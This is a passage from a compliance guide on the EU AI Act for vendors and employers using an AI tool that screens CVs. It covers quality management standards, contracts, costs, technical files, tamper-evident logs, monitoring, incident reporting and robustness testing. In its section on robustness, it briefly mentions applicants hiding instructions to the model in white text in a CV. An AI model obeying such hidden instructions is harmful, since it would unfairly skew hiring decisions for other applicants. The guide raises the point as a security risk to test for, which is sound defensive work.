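| Data | Procedures from collection and labelling to storage and retention | Origin and deletion date of every set of CVs |
| Risk and incidents | Risk management, monitoring after sale, serious incident reporting | Complaints log; on-call contact |
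| Communication and records | Procedures for dealing with authorities and customers, and for keeping records | Templates for notices; version register |
| Resources and accountability | Adequate resources, including security of supply; responsibilities of managers and staff | Back-up plan if a model supplier withdraws; chart of roles |

Most of these procedures would be familiar to a firm that makes lifts or medical devices. A software company that releases a new version every fortnight may have good engineering practices but have written few of them down.

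### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286:2026, the only standard published so far, covers this part of the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The standard is cited in the Official Journal, although the European Parliament's October briefing did not mention the citation. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, lists the standard as applicable from 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A vendor that follows EN 18286 can therefore benefit from a presumption of conformity.

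That presumption is narrow. An annex to CEN-CENELEC's draft links the standard to the 13 aspects in Article 17, to monitoring after sale under Article 72 and to the basic duty to write technical documentation. For risk management, the presumption applies only if the vendor's risk management system complies with Article 9. The annex provides no presumption that the CV tool is accurate, secure or free of bias.

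The draft describes good procedures more specifically than the Act does. A system's requirements must be complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with each other. A vendor would therefore have to settle the conflict between logging and privacy before it finalised the design. Test plans need numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting a result. The provider must also be able to identify each version and trace it to every business that received it.

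Providers have to document how they choose suppliers and keep monitoring them, with checks in proportion to the risk. The draft also recommends that providers consider consulting people whose rights are at stake. In recruitment, for example, it calls consultation with workers and their representatives essential for knowing which effects to investigate.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 differs

Many vendors will instead show the employer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires them to set an AI policy and objectives, assess risks and impacts, assign roles, check their performance and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls on subjects such as data, system life cycle and suppliers, and an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

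The two standards share a structure, but their purposes differ. Organisations use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage AI in line with their objectives as well as their obligations. The draft EN 18286 is for providers and defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, chiefly those of the AI Act. The draft's comparison of the two standards shows matching clauses on planning, support and improvement, but ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to the draft's strategy for regulatory compliance.

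A vendor with a working ISO/IEC 42001 system can reuse its role descriptions, document controls and procedures for correcting faults. It must still add the compliance strategy and make sure its incident reporting and monitoring after sale meet the Act's rules. ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act. The employer can take a certificate as a sign that the vendor is organised, but should still ask for the test results. As a deployer, the employer has no Article 17 duty, so ISO/IEC 42001 may suit its own use of AI better than EN 18286.

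### What to put in the contract

The Act regulates the CV tool vendor's contracts with its suppliers more closely than its contract with the employer. If the vendor builds on another company's language model or PDF reader, Article 25 requires a written agreement between them that specifies the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but that power doesn't extend to contracts between vendors and employers.

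The employer has a right to the instructions for use, which must state the tool's accuracy, but it has to negotiate for most other evidence. The terms below are illustrative, and the periods in them would depend on how often the employer hires.

| Subject | Term the employer could ask for | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Full results for each agreed claim before signing and with every release, including failures and sample sizes | The instructions give accuracy figures but need not include the underlying results |
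| New versions | 30 days' notice of changes to the model, the scoring rules or a supplier's model; one day for urgent fixes | No notice period for routine updates |
| Audit | Once a year and after a serious complaint, the employer or its auditor may run test CVs and inspect the version register in confidence | Authorities can demand documents and logs, but customers have no equivalent right |
| Logs | Export of the employer's own logs in a readable format, including for 12 months after the contract ends | Each party keeps only the logs it controls, for at least six months |
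| Failed claims | Notice within two working days if any agreed claim fails | The vendor must tell deployers about breaches of the Act, but a missed contractual threshold may not be one |
| Suspension | No fees while the tool is off for a suspected fault | The employer may have to suspend use, but the Act doesn't deal with fees |

The contract should include the claims and their thresholds, so that the employer has specific terms to enforce. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that vendor contracts increasingly include warranties of AI compliance. A warranty can help the employer recover money after a failure, but recruiters can't use it to check whether this month's version works.

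The vendor's agreement with the language model's supplier should include the same term on new versions. If the supplier replaces the model, the CV tool's scores can change even if the vendor hasn't changed its own code. The vendor can pass on notice of the change only if the supplier has to give it notice.

A small employer may not have the bargaining power to get its own audit, and a vendor with 300 customers can't host an auditor from each. A reasonable fallback is one independent report for all customers, plus a test account where the employer can score CVs it supplies. If only one is available, I'd choose the test account.

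People interviewed by McCormack and colleagues felt that even a site visit gave them no real way to trust a supplier's governance. Testing the tool with 200 CVs, by contrast, shows directly how it treats two-column layouts or foreign licences.

### When the employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an employer can take over the provider's duties in several ways:

- **Rebranding:** it puts its own name or trademark on the high-risk tool. The Act leaves room for a contract that allocates the duties differently, so an employer that wants its logo on the product should get the vendor's written agreement to keep them.
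- **Substantial modification:** it changes the tool in a way that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. Retraining the model on the employer's own past hires could qualify. Moving the interview cut-off from 60 to 70 should not, if the instructions provide for that setting.
- **New purpose for the tool:** it uses the warehouse scorer to choose staff for redundancy. A change to the purpose that the vendor assessed also counts as a substantial modification.
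- **New purpose for another system:** it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. The chatbot was not high-risk before, but ranking applicants makes it so.

The chatbot is probably the easiest case to fall into by accident, because nobody has to build or buy anything. If a recruitment team starts using one this way, the employer could become responsible for a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

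The original provider must normally help by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a term could take on all the provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to meet them. Approval of any new use in the inventory should therefore include a check of the supplier's terms.

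### What it costs

Mills gives a compliance cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system and attributes it to the European Commission, but doesn't identify the source document, so the figure is a weak basis for a budget. Mills also limits it to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules. Mills expects higher costs for other systems, and the CV tool is one of them.

A vendor can get a more useful estimate by counting days of work. The example below assumes a company with 40 staff, one high-risk product, two major releases a year and decent version control. The numbers are illustrative.

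| Work | First year (days) | Later years (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, roles and escalation route | 15 | 5 |
| Quality management procedures | 60 | 15 |
| Technical file and instructions | 40 | 15 |
| Tests for two releases | 40 | 40 |
| Supplier and customer contracts | 15 | 5 |
| Monitoring, complaints and incidents | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | **200** | **125** |

At €600 per day, staff time costs €120,000 in the first year and €75,000 a year after that. Legal advice might add €15,000 in the first year and €5,000 a year after that. The estimate leaves out repairs to the tool, which could cost more than everything else if a test reveals a serious problem.

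Testing is the easiest budget item to underestimate. The validity claim for the CV tool relies on two recruiters each rating 1,000 CVs, which takes about 13 working days in total at three minutes per CV. A vendor that collects new ratings for each release would spend most of its 20 testing days on that one claim.

A second product would cost less because the company could reuse its procedures. If its documentation, tests and monitoring took as long as the first product's, it would add 110 days, or €66,000, in its first year. The employer's costs are mainly staff time. If one recruiter spends half a day a week checking the tool's rankings and logs, that takes about 24 days a year and costs about €14,000 at the same rate.

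### What changes for small firms

Much of this cost does not depend on how many customers the vendor has. The first-year total of €135,000 is €450 per customer for a vendor with 300 customers and €4,500 per customer for a vendor with 30.

Article 17 lets providers scale their quality management to their size. It mentions small and medium-sized enterprises, start-ups and, since the Digital Omnibus, small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger. All of them must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires. A small vendor can therefore write a much shorter procedure than a large one, but it can't skip the bias test. The draft of EN 18286 doesn't include the proportionality rule in its list of presumptions of conformity, so a small firm that simplifies its quality management system should record why the simpler version is enough.

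In a company of eight people, one person may own most of the claims and also handle incidents, but the founder who built the model shouldn't approve its release alone. A colleague from customer support can compare the test results with the thresholds and refuse to sign if one is missing, provided the founder has agreed in writing to accept that refusal.

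## Keeping the technical file and the logs

The vendor of the CV tool needs a technical file and logs to support its claims. The file describes how the vendor designed and tested the tool, and the logs record what the tool did with each application. An auditor reads both to check whether the tool treated an applicant as it should have. The AI Act requires both from December 2027, but it specifies the file in much more detail than the logs.

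### What the file must hold

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the nine parts of the technical file that Article 11 requires.

Many developers already write two shorter documents that can supply some of this material. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a model's intended use, its test results for different groups and its limitations. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, describes why a dataset's creators collected it, what it contains, and how they selected, labelled and cleaned the data. Annex IV names datasheets as a way to describe training data but doesn't mention model cards.

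| Part of the file | What the CV tool's vendor writes | What a card or datasheet supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, user interface, links to the employer's software, instructions | Card: purpose and version |
| 2. Design and development | Bought-in components, design choices, trade-offs, training data, oversight measures, security, signed test reports | Datasheet: origin, labelling and cleaning of the CVs. Card: summary of results |
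| 3. Functioning and control | Accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable harms, input requirements | Card: accuracy by group, limitations |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why agreement with two recruiters is a suitable measure | Card: reasons for the metrics, if the writer gives any |
| 5. Risk management | The process required by Article 9 | Nothing |
| 6. Changes | What the vendor altered in each version, and why | Little beyond a version number |
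| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of other solutions | Nothing |
| 8. Declaration | Copy of the signed EU declaration of conformity | Nothing |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The monitoring plan and how it works | Nothing |

Cards and datasheets therefore help with the first four parts but add almost nothing to the last five. Even in the first four, a model card covers only the model, so a correct card may not mention a PDF reader that scrambles two-column CVs.

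Part 2 will probably take the most work. It requires test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so the vendor can't file only the runs that went well. It also covers decisions about trade-offs, so the vendor's entry on how long to keep old CVs belongs there. Part 7 will be long for now. The only published harmonised standard deals with quality management, so the vendor has to describe its own solutions for accuracy, data and human oversight.

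Smaller firms, such as a vendor with 40 staff, may complete a simplified form that the Commission must provide. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, matches its sections to the Act's articles.

The provider must keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke, each member state decides how authorities can still get these documents if the provider goes bankrupt.

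The Act's list of documents to keep doesn't include the model itself. A vendor that deletes version 3.2 after releasing 3.3 could have a complete technical file and still be unable to reproduce the old version's scores. Vendors should therefore archive each released version together with its surrounding software. If the tool calls a language model on a supplier's servers, the vendor can't archive that model, so the supply contract should specify how long the supplier will keep old versions running.

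### How complete published documentation is

The largest counts date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a better guide to past habits than to current ones. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

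Xinyu Yang and colleagues studied 7,433 dataset cards on the same site, also in 2024. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers biases and limitations, made up only about 2% of the text.

Those two studies measured whether developers had written something, not whether it was true. In an audit first released in 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues checked the accuracy of one item, the licence, for more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A vendor that copies a licence from a hosting page into its own datasheet may therefore record the wrong one.

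Few people who publish on these sites expect a regulator to read the result, so the figures can't show how good a commercial vendor's confidential file is. They also don't cover the longer reports that frontier developers publish with their models. They do suggest that an auditor should look first at limitations and evaluation, which are among the sections developers skip most and are the ones an employer most needs.

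Verma and colleagues, citing earlier research, attribute the gaps to developers often working on several projects at once and regarding documentation as time-consuming and optional. The resulting files lack details about quality checks and irregularities in the data, which are hard to reconstruct a year later.

### Decision records at a health IT company

One remedy is to write each part of the file when the team makes the decision it describes. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Engineering*, Helmer, Martens and colleagues (2024) tried this with a company of more than 1,500 employees that builds software for German health insurers. They started from the Fraunhofer catalogue, which was designed mainly for assessing a system after most of its development was done.

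Working with experienced staff, the researchers rewrote the catalogue's 242 requirements as development tasks and found that all of them applied to the company. They then merged similar tasks, which left 82, and assigned each to one of the company's seven project stages, from first idea to production.

Each task became a question for the team to answer. "Analyse your training data for bias", for example, turned into whether bias could be an issue in the data and, if so, what steps would reduce it. The team writes its answer in a decision record with these fields:

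- identifier, date and status (open, accepted or rejected);
- the people who took part;
- the issue and the decision;
- arguments for and against;
- methods and analysis tools used;
- related requirements and documents;
- project stage.

The company tried the records in two projects that had just begun. In one, the templates helped the team notice that its planned software would reach the third of four levels of AI autonomy, with limited human control. The team discussed the dangers and changed the proposed architecture. This was useful because an architecture is much easier to change before anyone has built it.

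The evidence on effort is weaker. The project aimed partly to keep extra work to a minimum, but Helmer and colleagues report no hours and had no comparison project. If each record took an hour, 82 records would take about ten working days, or a quarter of the 40 days the CV vendor budgeted for its file in the first year. No project had reached an audit by publication, so the claim that the records make audits easier remained untested. Some of the researchers had also helped write the catalogue.

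A small vendor can still copy the method, which requires only a template and a rule that no project moves to the next stage with an open record.

### What to log and who keeps it

The automatic logs that Article 12 requires must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, the Act adds a minimum list of what to log: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring systems, so the vendor has to write its own.

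The best place to start is with the questions an auditor might ask. In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) worked from such questions in two industrial projects.

The first project was a tool that extracted key facts from environmental permits for a federal agency. Its operators wanted to track the tool's confidence for each type of fact over time, while the agency's legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded. The project therefore logged version numbers, times, completion states, confidence values and users' corrections. In the second project, a platform for health data, auditors asked whether the system had checked patients' consent and which software libraries an analyst had used, which required records from quite different components.

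Waltersdorfer and colleagues refined the questions in several rounds with their partners and concluded that collection had to be automatic. They also warned against collecting everything, because of privacy and because irrelevant records can hide the useful ones. The projects show how to choose what to log, but the paper doesn't measure whether audits became faster or more accurate.

For the CV tool, the vendor should log at least these events:

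- every score, and every attempt to produce one that failed;
- what the recruiter did: opened the CV, changed the ranking, invited or rejected the applicant;
- every change to the model, the PDF reader, the settings or the interview cut-off;
- every access to a stored CV, and its deletion.

Each party has to keep only the logs it controls, so who keeps them depends on where the tool runs. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will hold most of the logs, and the employer should arrange regular exports. If the employer runs the tool itself, the vendor may hold no logs and needs an agreement to receive those its monitoring requires.

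The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and six months is short for hiring. If complaints arrive up to nine months after a rejection, as in the vendor's earlier decision about old CVs, some will arrive after the log has been deleted. Keeping both the logs and the CVs for twelve months would be easier to defend.

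### One entry for one score

The entry below uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and almost any change to the file gives a different one. The tool writes this entry when the recruiter closes the application, so that it holds both the score and what a person did with it. (A shorter entry at the moment of scoring guards against a crash in between.)

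| Field | Value | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 48213; 12 March 2026, 15:10:22 UTC | Put events in order and notice missing numbers |
| Vacancy | Employer E-031, vacancy W-118, warehouse | Find everyone who applied for the same job |
| Applicant | A-7741 | Follow one applicant without seeing a name |
| CV file | C-90562, hash 5e1f… | Confirm that the stored CV is the one the tool received |
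| Extracted text | PDF reader 2.8, hash c40a… | Check whether the reader scrambled the CV |
| Scoring | 09:42:07 UTC; tool 3.2.0, settings S-14, language model L-7 | Rerun the right version with the right settings |
| Result | 41 out of 100; cut-off 60; rank 87 of 140; no errors | Compare with the rerun |
| Reasons shown | No forklift licence found; little weight given to experience abroad | Compare with the CV |
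| Human action | Recruiter R-12 rejected the applicant without opening the CV | See whether anyone checked the score |
| Previous entry | Hash 9b27… | Check that nobody has altered the log |

The auditor fetches the CV from the encrypted store, checks its hash, extracts the text with reader 2.8 and scores it with version 3.2.0. Suppose the rerun also gives 41, but the extracted text omits a forklift licence listed in the CV's second column. The auditor has found the cause, and the entry shows that the recruiter could not have noticed the omission. If the language model's answers vary slightly between runs, the vendor has to state in advance how large a difference still counts as a match.

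After the vendor has deleted the CV, the auditor can still learn from the log which version of the system produced the score and whether a person looked at it. Because the codes in the log entry still count as personal data, the log also needs access controls and a deletion date.

### Showing that nobody has altered the log

A vendor facing a discrimination claim might be tempted to change an old score in the logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that Article 12 requires logging but not tamper evidence, a way to detect such changes. A common method is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry.

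A toy formula shows how this works. Each entry's hash is the last three digits of the sum of 7 times the previous hash and 13 times the score. The first entry uses 000 as its previous hash.

| Entry | Score | Previous hash | Hash | Hash if someone changes the first score to 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 000 | 533 | 793 |
| 2 | 68 | 533 | 615 | 435 |
| 3 | 55 | 615 | 020 | 760 |

If the vendor changes only the first score, the hash of entry 1 becomes 793 but entry 2 still contains 533, and this mismatch reveals the change. To hide it, the vendor has to recalculate every later entry, which changes the final hash from 020 to 760. Anyone who wrote down 020 before the change can prove that the log was altered. Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, which covers the whole entry and makes it infeasible to find a different entry with the same hash.

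The method therefore depends on somebody outside the vendor holding a copy of the latest hash, because a vendor that keeps the whole chain to itself can rewrite it undetected. Emailing the day's final hash to the employer every evening takes almost no effort and lets the employer detect such a rewrite. When the vendor deletes old entries, it keeps the hash of the last deleted entry as the starting point for the rest, so routine deletion doesn't look like tampering.

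An intact chain proves that nobody altered the entries after the outsider received the hash, but not that the entries were true when the tool wrote them. If the tool records that a recruiter opened a CV when the recruiter didn't, the chain preserves the false entry. To rule out such entries, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose having the system write its records inside protected hardware that certifies which code ran, though that code could still be wrong.

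A log can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that recorded hashes of web pages at 3,413 addresses. The service had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases it had stopped reading exactly at the program's size limit. Each hash was correct for the part the service had read but misleading about the whole page. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend stating, for every important record, whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what the collector left out.

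For the CV tool, the simplest way to check that the log is complete is to compare the number of entries with the number of applications the employer received. If 1,000 people applied and the log holds 940 scores, the missing 60 may be people whose CVs the tool couldn't read.

Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote mainly about AI agents that act with little supervision. They say a classifier that scores applications for a person to decide needs only a conventional audit. Chained log entries with an outside copy of the hash are cheap enough to justify anyway, but protected hardware would be excessive for this tool.

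### Monitoring after release

Test results describe the tool before sale, but applicants, jobs and file formats change afterwards. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check whether it still complies. The provider explains how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical file.

The Commission has to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin. The original Act would have made the template binding through an implementing act. After the Omnibus it is voluntary, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compliance briefing. A vendor that waits for the template will have little time to build the data collection behind its plan, so it should write a first version now. With illustrative limits, it might look like this:

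| What the vendor watches | Source | How often | When someone must investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs the PDF reader can't process | Logs | Weekly | Over 2% for any file type |
| Average score for each job type | Logs | Weekly | More than 5 points away from the test result |
| Recruiters' overrides | Logs | Monthly | Under 1% or over 20% |
| Impact ratio for women and men | Selection counts from employers | Quarterly | Below 0.9 in a group of 500 or more |
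| Qualified applicants scoring above 60 | New blind ratings of 200 CVs | Twice a year | Below 85% |
| Complaints | Employers | On arrival | Any that suggests discrimination |

If a result breaches these limits, the vendor should investigate before deciding that the claim has failed. If both recruiters rate 80 of the 200 CVs as qualified, the margin of error on the 85% figure is about eight percentage points either way, so a result of 80% could be chance. The vendor should then collect more ratings.

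The vendor can't fill in this table alone, because only employers know whom they interviewed. As deployers, employers must monitor the system according to the instructions and inform the vendor where relevant, but Article 72 says only that deployers "may" supply data. The contract should therefore specify which counts the employer sends the vendor each quarter.

### Reporting serious incidents

If monitoring or a complaint uncovers a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the market surveillance authority in the member state where it happened. The provider must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits depend on the type of incident:

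- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement, which roughly means a breach of law that harms people in several member states.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for other serious incidents, including most breaches of fundamental-rights law.

Discrimination by the CV tool would normally fall under the fifteen-day reporting limit, but a vendor with customers across the EU could face the two-day limit. The period can run from the day the deployer became aware, "where applicable", so an employer that takes a week to pass on a recruiter's complaint may use up the vendor's reporting time. A cautious vendor counts from the day the employer found out. The vendor may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

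After reporting, the vendor has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. Developers instinctively want to fix a fault within the hour, which could destroy the evidence. The vendor should switch the tool off, save a copy of the model, settings and logs, inform the authority, and only then release a repair.

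The hard part is deciding whether a pattern of low scores breaches equality law or just reflects a poor model. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft guidance to help with this in September 2025. The draft clarifies what makes an incident serious and how reporting one relates to duties under other EU laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The law firm expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, so a vendor should check for it before relying on the draft.

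The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is also confusing. The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties but left these two articles at 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats both as already applicable to AI in regulated products. Yet the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027 for hiring tools and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On the most natural reading, the vendor of a hiring tool has no duty to report until December 2027, because the tool isn't legally high-risk before then.

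### Which changes reopen a conclusion

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The vendor does not need one for changes it planned for in the original assessment, provided it described them in the file along with the measures that keep the system compliant. If it intends to retrain the model every quarter on new CVs, it should say so in the file before the first sale and set limits for each new version.

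Many smaller changes leave the legal assessment standing but make a test result out of date.

| Change | Claims to test again | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, or a new language model from the supplier | Validity, robustness, fairness | If unplanned and it affects compliance |
| New PDF reader | Robustness, and validity for the affected file types | Usually not, if the tool still complies |
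| Interview cut-off raised from 60 to 70 | Validity, fairness | No, if the instructions allow it |
| Warehouse tool offered for office jobs | All | Yes, if the original assessment covered only warehouse jobs |
| Many more applicants writing in a second language | Validity, robustness, fairness | No, because the tool hasn't changed |

A change to the cut-off is the easiest of these to overlook because the model stays the same. Suppose 50% of women and 54% of men score above 60, which gives an impact ratio of 0.93. If 24% of women and 30% of men score above 70, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 lowers the ratio to 0.80, and a claim that the ratio is at least 0.9 is no longer true.

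To catch such cases, the vendor can record next to each conclusion in the file the model version, PDF reader, cut-off, job types and mix of applicants it depends on. When one of these changes, the owner marks the conclusion as out of date until someone repeats the test. The employer also needs to know, since it may be choosing interviewees based on the old result.

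## Showing that a system is robust and secure

To be checkable, a robustness claim has to state the change it covers, the expected behaviour and the threshold. For example, a tool might score a CV identically in any font but reject a good applicant because the scan was crooked.

The AI Act leaves these choices to the provider. It defines neither the "appropriate level" of robustness that Article 15 requires nor the consistent performance that systems must maintain (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page includes a duty to declare accuracy figures but not robustness figures, so an employer that wants robustness figures should ask for them in the contract.

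*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses image recognition to show how narrow a robustness claim is. A classifier might have to keep a minimum accuracy when testers add visual noise of a stated severity. Passing that test doesn't show that it can handle blur or fog. For the CV tool, a comparable claim would be that, in version 3.2, changing warehouse applicants' CVs from one column to two without changing the words moves fewer than 1% of applicants across the 60-point cut-off.

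### Accidents, attacks and drift

Most changes to a CV are innocent. Applicants use different templates, make spelling mistakes, scan paper copies and use chatbots to improve their writing. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults of this kind.

The fifth paragraph covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's output or use, such as when an applicant hides instructions to the model in white text. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as treating unintended causes under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. The same weakness can fall under both. For example, a PDF reader that picks up white text will pass on a line accidentally left in from a template as well as an instruction deliberately hidden there.

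Drift is a change in the whole pool of CVs over time. If a training body replaces its forklift certificate with a digital badge, the tool may stop recognising the qualification even though its software hasn't changed. Last year's test can't reveal this because it contained no such badges.

Systems that keep learning after sale can also cause their own drift. If the CV tool retrains on people hired from its own shortlists, it gets no data on how rejected applicants would have performed. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

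### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | Example for the CV tool | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation test | Reformat CVs and compare the scores | How the tested changes affect CVs like those in the sample | Other changes and other kinds of CV |
| Adversarial testing by specialists | Experts try to get an unqualified applicant above 60 | That a weakness exists, and how much work it took to find | Whether a better attacker would find more |
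| Formal proof | Prove that no font change can alter the text the model receives | That a property holds for every input in a defined set | Everything outside the set |
| Statistical guarantee | Test a random sample and calculate a limit on the failure rate | An upper limit, with stated confidence | Very rare failures; groups missing from the sample |
| Monitoring in use | Track scores and unreadable files each week | That something has changed under real conditions | Failures that leave no trace in the figures |

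Formal proof gives the strongest result but is hardest to obtain for a large language model. It is more practical for the simpler software around the model. If the PDF reader discards fonts and colours, the vendor may be able to prove that these never reach the model. Changing them will then not affect the score, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same text.

Language models don't always give the same CV the same score. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models as CV screeners and ran each evaluation 20 times to allow for variation, even though they had set the randomness setting to zero. A vendor should likewise score some unaltered CVs several times, or it may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of a new layout.

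A stable result can also mean that the tool fails to respond to changes that matter. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the same model shortlisted every version of the CV. A test that only counted changed decisions would have rated it perfectly robust. The vendor should therefore pair each reformatting test with one that should change the result, such as deleting the forklift licence.

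### How many CVs are enough

Suppose the vendor draws 300 CVs at random from past warehouse applications, reformats them and finds that no decision flips. The true flip rate, p, could still be above zero. Each decision has a probability of 1 − p of staying the same, so if the CVs are independent, the probability that all 300 decisions stay the same is (1 − p)^300.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For n CVs:

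(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 CVs, p is 0.99%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests with no flips.

If some decisions flip, the bound is the value of p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many flips or fewer.

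| CVs tested | Flips | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.56% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 0.97% |
| 2,000 | 15 | 0.75% | 1.15% |

The last two rows apply to the vendor's claim that spelling and layout changes cause a "flip" (a score change of more than five points) in under 1% of CVs. If the planned test of 2,000 CVs finds 15 flips, the observed rate will be 0.75%, which looks like a pass, but the true rate could plausibly be above 1%. The upper bound on the true rate stays below 1% only if the test finds 12 flips or fewer. The vendor should decide before the test whether the 1% threshold applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound.

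Requiring zero failures isn't always sensible. A tool with a true flip rate of 0.5% comfortably meets a 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of processing 300 CVs without a flip. A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject such a tool.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Random sampling:** the CVs come at random from the population the claim covers. A sample of tidy CVs says little about scans.
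- **Independence:** one CV's result doesn't predict another's. If 300 CVs use only 30 templates and every CV on a template behaves alike, the test has 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%.
- **A fixed plan:** the vendor sets the sample size in advance and reports every run. Otherwise it could repeat the test until it got a clean one.
- **One version:** the model, the PDF reader and the settings stay the same throughout.
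- **A working test:** the altered CVs reach the tool, and the test software records the flips correctly.

The bound also applies only to the sample as a whole. If 20 of the 300 CVs are scans, the upper bound for scans alone is 14%, even if none of the 20 flips. A vendor that makes a claim about scanned CVs needs a separate sample of them.

This arithmetic applies to randomly chosen CVs, so it doesn't limit what an attacker can do by searching for the rare CV that works.

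### What happens when testers reformat CVs

Published results suggest that a clean test result would be a notable achievement for a screener built on a small language model. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV in five forms. The variants were wordier, rearranged into paragraphs, polished in the style of AI writing or scrambled as if by a poor file reader. A program rejected any variant that changed the facts. Six small open models then scored each CV separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of pairs of candidates.

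Changing only the presentation changed the results of between 28.5% and 45.6% of these comparisons. The model that was best at recognising the stronger candidate did so 78.1% of the time, but 29.6% of its results still changed.

These figures count even a tie that became a narrow win as a change, so they don't measure the share of applicants who would lose an interview. Some pairs were equally qualified, so a one-point difference could change the result. The CVs were synthetic, and the models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the best current ones. Chen and Xiao treat their margins of error as exploratory because they had only 17 occupations. They calculated these margins by resampling whole occupations, since CVs for the same job aren't independent.

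In one model examined more closely, simulated file-reading errors changed 47.2% of comparisons, while wordier text changed 25.2%. The relative size of these effects may differ in other models, but the CV tool's vendor has good reason to test its PDF reader early.

The order of CVs can also affect which one a model chooses. Roy and colleagues had their four models choose the better of two CVs. All four picked the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. A tool that scores each CV separately avoids this problem. A vendor whose tool compares candidates directly should run every comparison in both orders.

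### What a robustness audit should cover

Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for auditing robustness from them. These include defining the audit's scope and exclusions, checking the quality of the test data, tracing selected failures through the whole system and repeating the assessment after relevant changes.
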